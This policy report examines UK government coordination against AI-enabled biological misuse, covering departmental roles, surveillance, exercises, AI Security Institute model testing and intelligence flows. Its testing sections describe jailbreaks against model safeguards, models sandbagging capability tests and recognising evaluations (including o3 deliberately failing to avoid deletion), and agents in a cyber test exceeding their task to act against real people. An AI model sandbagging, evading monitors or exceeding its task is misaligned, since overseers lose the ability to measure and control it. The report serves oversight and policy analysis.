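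No outcome is devoted to AI, and in its July list the government put most of its work on AI misuse under the responsible innovation outcome. This work includes AISI's published assessments of frontier models and a search for options to legislate. That made DSIT the lead, even though Narayan had told Parliament in January that four other departments managed the weapons risks. The work is now probably split between the Cabinet Office, which has AISI, and the business department. *Machinery of Government changes* does not mention responsible innovation, so people outside government cannot be sure who now leads that outcome.

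That outcome was always partly about industry. In 2023 the government defined success as a good environment for small companies, an attractive market for investors and an international reputation for good practice. None of these would show whether misusing biology had become harder. The government's list of achievements in prevention for 2025–26 also includes a £45 million fund to grow Britain's engineering biology industry.

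### How the bodies would handle an engineered outbreak

If patients in an English city fell ill with a virus designed with help from AI, UKHSA would probably notice first. It works with hospitals that use metagenomics, a method of reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected microbe, so they can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were setting up or running such a service for severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospital sites were sending data to a national UKHSA platform.

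If the virus's genetic sequence looked odd, the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of laboratories that Dstl leads for the Ministry of Defence, would investigate its origin. Its members cover human, animal and plant disease as well as food, because an attacker could target any of them. They now share a first analysis tool and, with help from Canada's public health agency, have completed a computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering. Their procedures for raising the alarm and keeping samples usable as evidence were still in draft in July, and the consortium does not expect to declare an initial operating capability until 2027.

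Other departments would join quickly. The police would look for whoever was responsible, and the Home Office would deal with the border. The health department and UKHSA would organise vaccines and treatments, the Foreign Office would work with other governments, and the environment department would lead the clean-up of contaminated places. The Cabinet Office would coordinate them all. Health is largely devolved, so the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would run much of the response in their own territories.

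None of the 15 outcomes covers finding out whether AI played a part. Forensic scientists might find signs of engineering in the virus, but those signs wouldn't necessarily reveal which software the designer used. An AI company's records could be better evidence if the attacker had used a model hosted by that company. AISI would be the obvious body to advise on this.

### Committees, a panel and a fund

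The 2023 strategy made the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, responsible for the whole plan. The minister chairs meetings with colleagues from other departments and reports to Parliament every year. A senior official oversees delivery, answers to the minister and reports to the Cabinet committee on national security. A coordination unit in the Cabinet Office tracks what departments have promised.

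Officials seem to meet more regularly than ministers, whose briefings and meetings are described only as "frequent" in the government's July account. Directors general, the civil servants one rank below the head of a department, meet every quarter to review progress. The departments' chief scientific advisers do the same in a group on chemical, biological and radiological security, as do officials from the UK and devolved governments. Departments also report on their work to a central database twice a year.

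The lead minister has also changed often. Oliver Dowden held the post when the strategy came out in June 2023, followed by Pat McFadden, Darren Jones and, since July 2026, Louise Haigh, whose new titles appear in *Ministerial Appointments*. Haigh has presumably inherited the biosecurity role, since the strategy attaches it to the post. Having four lead ministers in just over three years makes the permanent officials more important to a plan that runs to 2030.

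Outside experts advise government through the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. DSIT set it up in 2023 under another name, and the UK government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* lists 19 early members. They included Lalitha Sundaram, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and people from drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. Only one came from a frontier model developer, Google DeepMind. That was a reasonable mix for a panel on engineering biology, but a weak one for advice on chatbots. A second group of experts joined in the year to July 2026, so the balance may have changed.

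The panel gives experts access to officials and has had some influence, but it can't make ministers decide anything. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025), which covers the strategy's first two years, DSIT published its synthesis screening guidance on the panel's recommendation. In January 2026 Nelson's think tank presented a cost-benefit study of screening to DSIT and members of the panel. Lord Vallance described the meeting in a written answer the next month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), and added that DSIT was still monitoring how many organisations followed the guidance.

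The panel may also need a new chair. Vallance chaired it as science minister until he left DSIT. On 24 July he became chair of the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The new government has no science minister, so it isn't clear who should succeed him on the panel.

The Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government fund for urgent threats to national security, gives central government a little money to encourage departments to cooperate. It pays for projects that departments might otherwise leave out of their own budgets. The government gave a figure of £15 million for biosecurity in both 2025 and 2026, but did not make clear whether this was the same money.

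Most of the projects it has described concern natural disease. They include collecting data on drug resistance from private veterinary laboratories, checking poultry farms for weaknesses against bird flu, and carrying out border tests on meat imported for raw pet food. Others relate more closely to deliberate misuse. One will use a "red team", people acting as an adversary, to inform the Home Office's work on the security of pathogens and toxins. The 2025 plans also included work on the security of gene synthesis.

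This emphasis is defensible because better surveillance helps against outbreaks of any cause. But £15 million doesn't give the Cabinet Office much leverage over departments with far larger budgets. The new animal and plant health centre at Weybridge alone is due to receive £1 billion.

### The Biothreats Radar

The Biothreats Radar is a shared online dashboard of current biological threats. A team in the National Situation Centre, the Cabinet Office unit that gathers data for ministers in a crisis, released the first version in May 2025. One page listed every threat the team was monitoring, and others gave updates on each threat or showed the health system's spare capacity.

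The Radar covers diseases of people, animals and plants, and combines government data with open-source intelligence (publicly available information such as news stories and public health bulletins). More data should come from the National Biosurveillance Network, which includes a searchable catalogue of 49 important pathogen datasets and a service that handles requests to share them. The catalogue shows analysts what data exist, but they still have to request the data itself. The government plans to add more than 70 further datasets, along with results from sewage, air and hospital surveillance.

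By July 2026, 14 departments and agencies were using the Radar. Under the strategy's original plan, a worsening threat would trigger a review by senior decision-makers, who would recommend action to ministers where necessary. The government has not published the threat level that triggers a review.

The Radar's first known use in a real emergency came after an outbreak of Andes hantavirus on the cruise ship MV Hondius in April 2026. UKHSA led the British response, working with the Foreign Office, the NHS, the armed forces and the devolved governments. They traced and isolated contacts, sent a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena and parachuted medical support into the remote island of Tristan da Cunha. The government reported that it had used the Radar during the outbreak but did not say what the Radar contributed. The outbreak was also a relatively easy test of the Radar, because the virus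 was already known and the source was identifiable.

The Radar's main limitation for AI-enabled threats is that it tracks diseases. It would pick up an engineered virus only after the virus had made someone ill, or perhaps reached the sewage. Earlier warning might come from a worrying result in a model test, a company's report of suspicious requests or an unusual DNA order, but the government has not listed any of these among the Radar's inputs. The government plans to add automated detection and share classified data, which could help combine some of these signs with the health data.

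### What Exercise Pegasus tested

Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was a national rehearsal for a pandemic. It was a "Tier 1" exercise, the most senior kind, which involves ministers, and the UK's first for a pandemic since 2016. Thousands of people from every nation and region of the UK took part, including emergency workers. The government called it the largest pandemic exercise of its kind in British history.

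The scenario was an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but occasionally cause meningitis or paralysis. Over three main days, participants responded to the virus's emergence, tried to contain it, and then tried to limit the harm after containment failed. The designers kept most of the details secret so that participants would react as they would in a real crisis.

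Pegasus formally trialled the Radar and tested a draft plan for how health and social care would respond to a respiratory pandemic. It also tested whether national, devolved and local bodies could work together. The government has since promised to adapt the plan for diseases that spread in other ways, and to prepare response plans for all five main routes of transmission.

The government's published account of Exercise Pegasus mentions neither AI nor a deliberate release. The exercise is still relevant to AI-enabled threats because hospitals would need beds, tests and protective equipment whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Its designers also meant the lessons to apply to many diseases.

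A biological attack would raise problems that a natural outbreak doesn't. Investigators would want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors and scientists would want to study them. Ministers might have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to accuse a foreign state, and also plan for a second release elsewhere. If AI seemed to have been involved, somebody would have to contact the company that provided it and find out whether other users were asking for the same help.

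Government has practised some of this separately. Counter-terrorism police in the east of England and the Ministry of Defence ran a major exercise on how police, emergency and specialist services would respond to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident. Plans for the year to July 2027 include another exercise with counter-terrorism police, one for the health system, and a tabletop exercise for the forensics consortium on a deliberate release.

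These exercises are useful, but they leave a gap. The pandemic exercise involved a natural virus, and the security exercises seem smaller and more focused on the scene of an incident. The hardest case for the system is probably an outbreak that grows into a pandemic while nobody knows whether it was deliberate. Britain has not publicly reported a national exercise on that scenario, though it may have held one in secret.

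The government planned to publish its findings from Pegasus in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise. Until then, outsiders know what Pegasus covered but not how well the participants performed.

### How well the coordination works

In July 2026 the government reported progress on all 15 outcomes and said that it was on track to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. Decent evidence supports some of this. The Radar went from a prototype to a tool with 14 user organisations in little more than a year. The data-sharing service opened, Pegasus went ahead on time, and a new pandemic strategy followed in March 2026.

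Some of the government's July 2025 plans were also behind schedule a year later. It had hoped to extend the hospital metagenomics service from 10 NHS trusts to "up to 30", but reached 18 sites. It had wanted a formal operating procedure for microbial forensics, but had only a draft. It had planned to procure the main suppliers for UKHSA's new laboratory campus at Harlow, but in July 2026 it was still preparing to look for a main construction contractor. It also left open for another year whether to make DNA screening compulsory.

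Some of the targets were loose enough that the government can fairly deny missing them. Delays like these are common in large public programmes, but they matter more here because AI is moving faster than the strategy's timetable. In July, the government acknowledged that the technology was outpacing traditional policy, creating gaps in regulation and preparedness.

It is harder to judge whether responsibility should be split among so many bodies. A single biosecurity department would be simpler, but it would have to take surveillance from the health service or forensics from defence scientists, and the end of DSIT has shown how disruptive such moves can be. Dividing the lead roles mostly makes sense for natural disease. It works worst for AI misuse, which is relevant to at least four outcomes but isn't the main purpose of any.

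The July changes may have made this worse. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warns that putting AI policy in a different department from digital and data policy will make good decisions harder. The article is about government in general, but the problem applies to the Radar, because improving it takes AI tools, data-sharing rules and computer systems that work across departments. Having AISI and the Radar in one department, however, should make it easier to connect what a model can do with what the health system is detecting. In October 2026 the government also brought UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency into a National AI Biosecurity Initiative with a new research body (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

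Accountability is the weakest part of the arrangement. The lead minister can call colleagues to a meeting but cannot run their departments, so a body that falls behind mainly risks embarrassment. The public lists of leads name organisations, not the officials responsible. In the 2023 strategy, the government promised an outside board of scientists, innovators and investors to challenge the minister and senior official, but neither of its two progress reports mentions one.

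Parliament has also received little information. The government promised in its strategy to report to Parliament every year, but the first implementation report came out after two years, though ministers may have updated Parliament in other ways. Both reports list achievements and "ambitions", often without a number or a firm date. The government has a framework with figures on progress towards each outcome, updated every year, but it is an internal document. Some of the work has to stay secret for national security, which justifies withholding part of the framework but is a poor reason to withhold figures on hospital testing, laboratory building or how many companies screen DNA orders.

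## How government tests AI models for biological capability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether frontier models could help someone misuse biology, and how easily a user could get past the safeguards against this. The government set up the institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, from a taskforce it had created earlier that year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

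When AISI took its present name on 14 February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work did not change much. AISI had already been testing models on biology, and ten months later the Trends Report still included research on whether people were becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots.

### Access by agreement

AISI can use any model on sale as an ordinary customer, and it can download open-weight models without permission. But it needs the developer's help to test a closed model before launch or without the public version's safeguards. Some companies provide this help. In May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards, and it has also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The companies benefit because AISI finds weaknesses that they can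 fix before anyone exploits them.

Even a co-operative company may give AISI only partial access to its models. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, that is, train them further on material it chooses. It also doesn't always give them as much computing time, or as good supporting software, as a determined attacker might. AISI warns that it may therefore underestimate what the models can do.

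AISI has no power to require access to models or delay their release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It lists the lack of legal powers over access and release as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

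### What the models know

AISI's simplest test is a set of open-ended questions, more than 280 each in biology and chemistry, about designing experiments, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. AISI also gave the questions to people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, to compare their results with the models'.

These experts scored 38% in biology. In 2022 the leading models scored about 40% lower than the experts, or roughly 23%. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than they did, or about 61%, so it still lost about two marks in five.

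In other questions, someone describes a failed experiment and asks for help troubleshooting it. The experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could. The best scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts.

AISI also tests models with photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, because a beginner may not know how to describe the problem. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Models scored much lower until mid-2025, when they overtook the experts.

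These tests are quick to repeat, and AISI normally runs each one ten times on every model, which makes them useful for tracking progress. But they measure only the quality of the answers. The user in an exam question has already noticed the problem and described it properly, whereas a real beginner might not realise anything was wrong. The troubleshooting answers are marked by AI models, and AISI is still working on how to check that marking.

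In a more demanding test, a model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two AI graders score the protocol out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some of these tried in a laboratory, where they proved workable. This is stronger evidence than a score alone, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions.

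AISI has also given models search and software tools and asked them to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By late 2025, the models could find the right sequences in online databases without being told where to look. They struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order, but AISI thinks their help might still cut weeks of specialist work to days.

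### What novices can do with them

AISI measures uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Exams can't measure it, because nobody is using the model to carry out a task. In the Trends Report's main biology result of this kind, people without a scientific background had to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

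The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11, and the AI group's odds would be 4.7 times that, or 0.52. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the success rate, so the AI group's rate would be 0.52 divided by 1.52, or 34%. That is about 3.4 times the internet group's rate.

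AISI published the ratio without either group's success rate. The ratio's practical meaning depends heavily on the internet group's success rate, as this table illustrates with made-up rates.

| Success with the internet alone (assumed) | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 35 |
| 10% | 34% | 243 |
| 50% | 82% | 325 |

The reported ratio of 4.7 could mean that most people with AI still failed, if the task was nearly impossible without it, or that most succeeded, if about half could do the task without AI. These would be very different findings for a minister. The ratio itself is also uncertain. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 47%.

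A feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone can carry it out. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested novices at the bench, found no sign of uplift on its main outcome, and many people took this as confirmation that practical skill was the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the trial and makes that conclusion less certain. It examines one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, choose a method of joining them, and then do the work by hand.

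In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had asked for the right pieces, and only 12 went on to succeed, so nearly four in five seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, about twice the 21% in the original analysis.

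In their conversations with participants, the models often gave wrong advice, which helps to explain this. Models in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If bad advice held novices back in 2025, repeating the trial today could find more uplift. The 41% may overstate bench skill, since the people who chose correctly could also have been more capable. Still, the trial is now weaker evidence that a lack of practical skill will keep novices from succeeding.

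AISI has done laboratory studies of its own, but has published little about them. It reported in 2025 that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not establish that using the model more caused the success, because more determined people may both ask more questions and do better work, and people who give up early stop asking. AISI has said it hopes to release more of these results.

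Studying complete novices makes sense if the fear is that AI will let anyone make a pathogen, but it would miss how much AI helps people with some training. A biology graduate with some laboratory experience would find it easier to spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI might help that person more.

### Testing the safeguards

A model's knowledge of dangerous biology is less of a worry if users can't extract it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some add separate systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. AISI tests these safeguards by having experts pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

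By December 2025, AISI had found an attack that got past the safeguards on each system it had tested. The information it extracted was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. But the attacks had become much harder to find, especially in biology, which companies defend more heavily than most subjects. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break another released six months later.

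AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort, which is real progress, but it still amounts to one working day for an expert. Few people have that expertise, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer, so even this delay would probably stop many casual attempts. It would be a much smaller obstacle to a state.

Other developers had done less, and some recent models failed against simple attacks that anyone could find. Safeguards also don't seem to improve by themselves as models get more capable. In a public competition that covered many kinds of harmful request, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into safeguards. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because users can remove the safeguards.

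These tests measure whether a model complies, which is only part of the risk. They don't show whether a novice could understand the answer, or whether the company would notice the attacker and close the account. They also describe the safeguards only on the day of the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes an attempt to track later changes. The American non-profit, which works on preventing pandemics, regularly gives 542 biology prompts to a range of models. Most models' results hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57%. Biologists probably welcomed that change, but a safeguard could also weaken after launch, and AISI's pre-launch test would then no longer describe the product people were using.

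### The newest findings: agents that rebuild biological tools

In July 2026 the government promised to publish a second Trends Report within 12 months. The first report, still the latest on AISI's website in early December, covers models released up to October 2025, so its results are an outdated guide to what the best models can do now.

AISI's newest published work on biology, an October 2026 study with SecureBio, concerns specialised AI tools rather than the user's knowledge. Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but withhold the software, to make money or to control who uses it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could rebuild such a tool from the paper's description.

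The researchers gave four AI models the original tool's training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours to rebuild the tool without internet access. Each model made three attempts with the full scientific paper about the tool and three with only the abstract. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on the same measure.

ProteinMPNN, a widely used tool that proposes a sequence for a protein of a given shape, was within the agents' reach. With the paper, the best attempt by Claude Opus 5 scored 112.5% of the original. The open-weight models did well too, with best attempts of 97.7% for Kimi K3 and 82.4% for Qwen3.8. (A score above 100% doesn't mean that the agent built a better tool. It had simply concentrated on the one measure that counted.)

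All four models also matched a commercial molecule-design tool at producing chemically valid molecules. This measure was fairly undemanding and doesn't show that the molecules would do anything useful.

No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on average, but it returned known structures from a catalogue it had built instead of designing new ones. Two attempts by Claude Opus 5 reached about 60%, but nearly all the resulting proteins lacked a structural feature common in natural proteins and in the original tool's designs. Kimi K3 scored zero on every attempt.

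The failures are hard to interpret because the original developers' training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours. A longer run might have worked. The successes are also hard to interpret, because ProteinMPNN is old and popular enough that the models could have learned its code in training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with seven of the 48 attempts at the other two tools.

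Even so, an average attempt cost only $13 to $31, depending on the tool. Rebuilding AlphaFold2 a few years earlier had taken dozens of academics, although that was a much larger job. Withholding a dangerous tool's code may therefore provide less security than its developer thinks, particularly when open-weight agents can do some of the rebuilding. However, the agents were given the training data, which a real imitator would have to find, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest looking further at controls on data.

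The study also shows that access to models can be difficult in practice. The researchers tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. AISI had tested that model before its launch, so the team was presumably using a version with its normal safeguards on. The refusal was a good sign for the safeguards, but it left one of the strongest models out of a government study of what such models can do.

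### Do the tests look at the right things?

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the considerable gap between biosecurity tests and an estimate of actual risk. Estimating the risk of an attack also requires knowing how many people want to carry one out, whether they could get the materials and how likely the police are to catch them. AISI accepts part of this criticism and warns that performance in controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world.

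Critics disagree about whether exam scores overstate or understate the risk. Those who think laboratory work is the main obstacle to misuse see the scores as alarmist. By contrast, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. AISI's own evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows convincingly that models give good advice but much less convincingly that novices can act on it.

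The biology chapter of the Trends Report covers general-purpose language models but has no comparable results for specialised tools trained on biological data. That gap made some sense when the models and the tools posed separate risks. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could now help people to modify harmful tools or build their own, and so get round the safeguards on existing ones.

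The October study is a useful partial answer because it treats the agent and the tool as a single problem. But it measured how well agents could copy three tools, none of which the researchers had chosen for being especially dangerous. AISI has published much less on the separate question of how much harm someone could do with the most worrying biological tools.

### Models that know they are being tested

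A test can't reliably measure what a model can do if the model deliberately performs worse than it could, which is known as "sandbagging". Sandbagging would be especially serious in biology because a dangerous capability might go unnoticed until after release.

AISI found that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. To see whether they did it unprompted, it searched more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no written reasoning about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

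A model can deliberately underperform on a capability test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the American think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test, with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test. Nobody had told it to protect itself, but the researchers had designed the situation to invite that response, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary testing.

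Models also seem to be good at recognising tests. IAPS cites work by Apollo Research in which frontier models could reliably tell records of tests from records of real use, and sometimes changed their behaviour as a result. A biology exam is easy to recognise as a test, but this only distorts the result if the model then underperforms on purpose.

Models have shown no sign of holding back in biology on a large scale, since their scores have kept rising, but a rising score could still be below a model's best. The main reassurance from AISI's 2025 search for such behaviour came from reading what models wrote while they worked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. The 2025 search is therefore less reassuring about the models of late 2026 than it was about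 the models it covered.

AISI's second method looks for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity instead of its words. It worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a more complicated task. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary connection to a company's product doesn't provide.

### Keeping up

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that faster development and the soaring cost of computing were putting pressure on evaluators just as models were becoming harder to measure. An extra £120 million for AISI should help with the cost. Daws' *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) reported that the institute also published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

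In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber security tests had used their internet access to act against real people, going well beyond their assigned task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most evaluation work by 1 October. The incident didn't involve biology, but AISI's plasmid tests also gave models access to online sources, so the same precautions are relevant to them.

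### Who sees the results first

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and published occasional reports on particular models. It then published the Trends Report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are evolving.

The report presents only some of AISI's biology findings, combines results from many tests, and doesn't name the models or the companies. AISI says that it wants to show trends, not rank developers, and that it withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

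The second reason is a good one for keeping dangerous questions secret, but it hardly applies to the success rates behind the 4.7 figure, which would teach an attacker nothing. Leaving out names also prevents readers from learning which companies' safeguards gave way to simple attacks. AISI has been more open elsewhere. It published a named assessment of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the October study of biological tools names every AI model it tested. AISI depends on companies for early access, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, and outsiders can't check whether it softens its findings.

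Companies and governments still see more than the public does. AISI explains in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that its chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments to inform decisions about model releases and policy. Telling the company early makes sense because only the company can fix a closed model.

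Much less is public about what happens inside government. AISI has not named the officials who receive its biology results or said how soon ministers see them. Louise Haigh and Kanishka Narayan, the Cabinet Office ministers now responsible for the institute, presumably see them. The departments that manage the weapons risks presumably do too, alongside the intelligence agencies' own assessments.

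## How threat intelligence reaches ministers and affects their choices

AISI's tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether anyone plans to misuse it. Ministers depend on the intelligence agencies and the police to learn about such plans. A warning usually passes through several bodies, most of which work in secret, before ministers decide how to respond.

### Collecting the information

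MI5 investigates threats inside the UK, MI6 recruits sources abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, studies foreign weapons programmes, and counter-terrorism police build cases against suspects. AI companies have also become a source of intelligence, because they can see what their users ask for.

Biological weapons programmes are unusually hard to spy on because much of the equipment is also used in ordinary laboratories. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet Union's secret programme, but Britain learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. One person using a chatbot would leave far less evidence, and if they ran an open-weight model on a private computer, an AI company might see none of it.

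### Joint assessment

The Joint Intelligence Committee, a Cabinet Office body of agency heads and senior officials, turns reports from many sources into an agreed judgement for ministers. Government analysts use a fixed scale of words for probability, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35% and "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%. A minister who doesn't know the scale could easily take "realistic possibility" to mean 10%.

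Caveats can also disappear. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons criticised the government's public dossier for leaving out the committee's warnings about how thin the intelligence was. It also found that the reports behind a judgement about recent Iraqi stocks of biological agents were seriously flawed. British intelligence has therefore both missed most of a huge biological weapons programme in one country and reported stocks that did not exist in another.

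Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, announced the agency's new AI Threat Assessment Centre on 13 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). The centre draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. McCallum said that it would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government "a single version of the truth", so that departments would not bring ministers competing views.

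Agreement should help a busy minister, but an agreed assessment can still be wrong, as the Iraq case shows. None of the centre's three named partners specialises in pathogens, although AISI has a chemistry and biology team, so for a biological threat the centre would probably also need Dstl and UKHSA.

### Scientific advice

Dstl's scientists can say whether a reported method would work or what a seized sample contains. After the 2018 Salisbury poisonings, they identified the nerve agent. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, told an interviewer that the laboratory had been categorical about Russia's responsibility. Dstl's chief executive later explained that the scientists had not identified where the agent was made, and that the government had used other intelligence to conclude that Russia was responsible. That conclusion was well supported, but Johnson had wrongly attributed it to the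 laboratory.

Most large departments have a chief scientific adviser, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser serves the prime minister and Cabinet. In an emergency, that adviser normally chairs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose papers became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic. SAGE meets once there is an emergency, but no equally visible group considers worrying results about an AI model that nobody has yet misused.

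### The classified assessment and the public register

The National Security Risk Assessment puts very different dangers on one scale. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. To judge the likelihood of an attack, they consider what potential attackers intend, how exposed their targets are and what the attackers are capable of, which is the factor AI mainly affects.

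The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's classified National Security Risk Assessment. In the January 2025 edition, the government put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25% and placed its impact in the highest category. Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of biological security, wrote in the UK government's July 2026 implementation report that biological risks "regularly top" the register. They do, but mostly because of natural pandemics, so their ranking reveals little about the chance of an attack.

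A warning about AI could be overlooked here for two reasons. First, officials assess attacks over the next two years, which suits a known terrorist group better than a technology whose effects may build up over five. Second, they have tended to treat AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-running trend that makes other dangers worse. Since 2025 they have described such risks in a separate document, so an analyst updating the attack scenario has to remember to include AI.

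Relying on a single scenario can mislead ministers. They had been warned about pandemics, which were already near the top of the national risk register. But the COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners had concentrated on influenza.

### Ministers and the sponsoring department

The National Security Council, which the prime minister normally chairs, brings together the ministers responsible for defence, foreign policy and domestic security. It can settle a dispute between departments, provide money or order more work. It can't make law, so somebody has to sponsor a bill if legislation is needed.

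The sponsoring department writes the policy, estimates its costs, consults the people it would affect and competes with other departments for time in Parliament. The response to a threat can stall at this stage if no department is clearly responsible for it, even if everyone on the council takes the threat seriously. The sponsor would probably be the Home Office for toxins, the Cabinet Office for frontier models and DBIST for DNA orders, though responsibility for the last two is not settled.

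Much of this route is on record, but only in outline.

| Stage | What the public can usually see | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Prosecutions, speeches, companies' disclosures | Sources, targets and most abandoned plots |
| Joint assessment | Which bodies do it, and their scale of probability | Nearly all the judgements |
| Scientific advice | Some research, and SAGE papers after an emergency | Most work on weapons |
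| Risk assessment | The National Risk Register | Full scenarios and the evidence behind them |
| National Security Council | Some announcements | Papers, minutes and disagreements |
| Sponsoring department | Consultations, bills and estimates of cost | Officials' advice to ministers |

People outside government can see how the system is meant to work and some of what it produces. They can't trace a single warning about AI and biology from its source to a decision, so they can't say how often such warnings reach ministers.

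### What officials have said in public

On 14 July 2026 the UK government said that hostile states and other actors "remain interested" in obtaining biological material and using it to do harm. It did not name an agency as the source or say how confident it was. The word "interested" describes intent and doesn't mean that these actors have a working weapon or have used AI to seek one.

The same assessment warned that attackers might corrupt the biological data that developers use to train AI, or tamper with automated laboratories. In these less familiar attacks, AI would be the target, and tests of what a chatbot tells its users would not reveal them.

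In August, Bloomberg reported that British officials were increasingly concerned that AI could make biological weapons easier to create, and that ministers were considering new legislation (carried by *The Star* as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*). The account of ministers' plans came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the government was monitoring the risks and "actively weighing" what more it might need to do. The report is reasonable evidence that officials were worried, but it doesn't show why. They could have been responding to secret intelligence, or to public scientific papers and company warnings.

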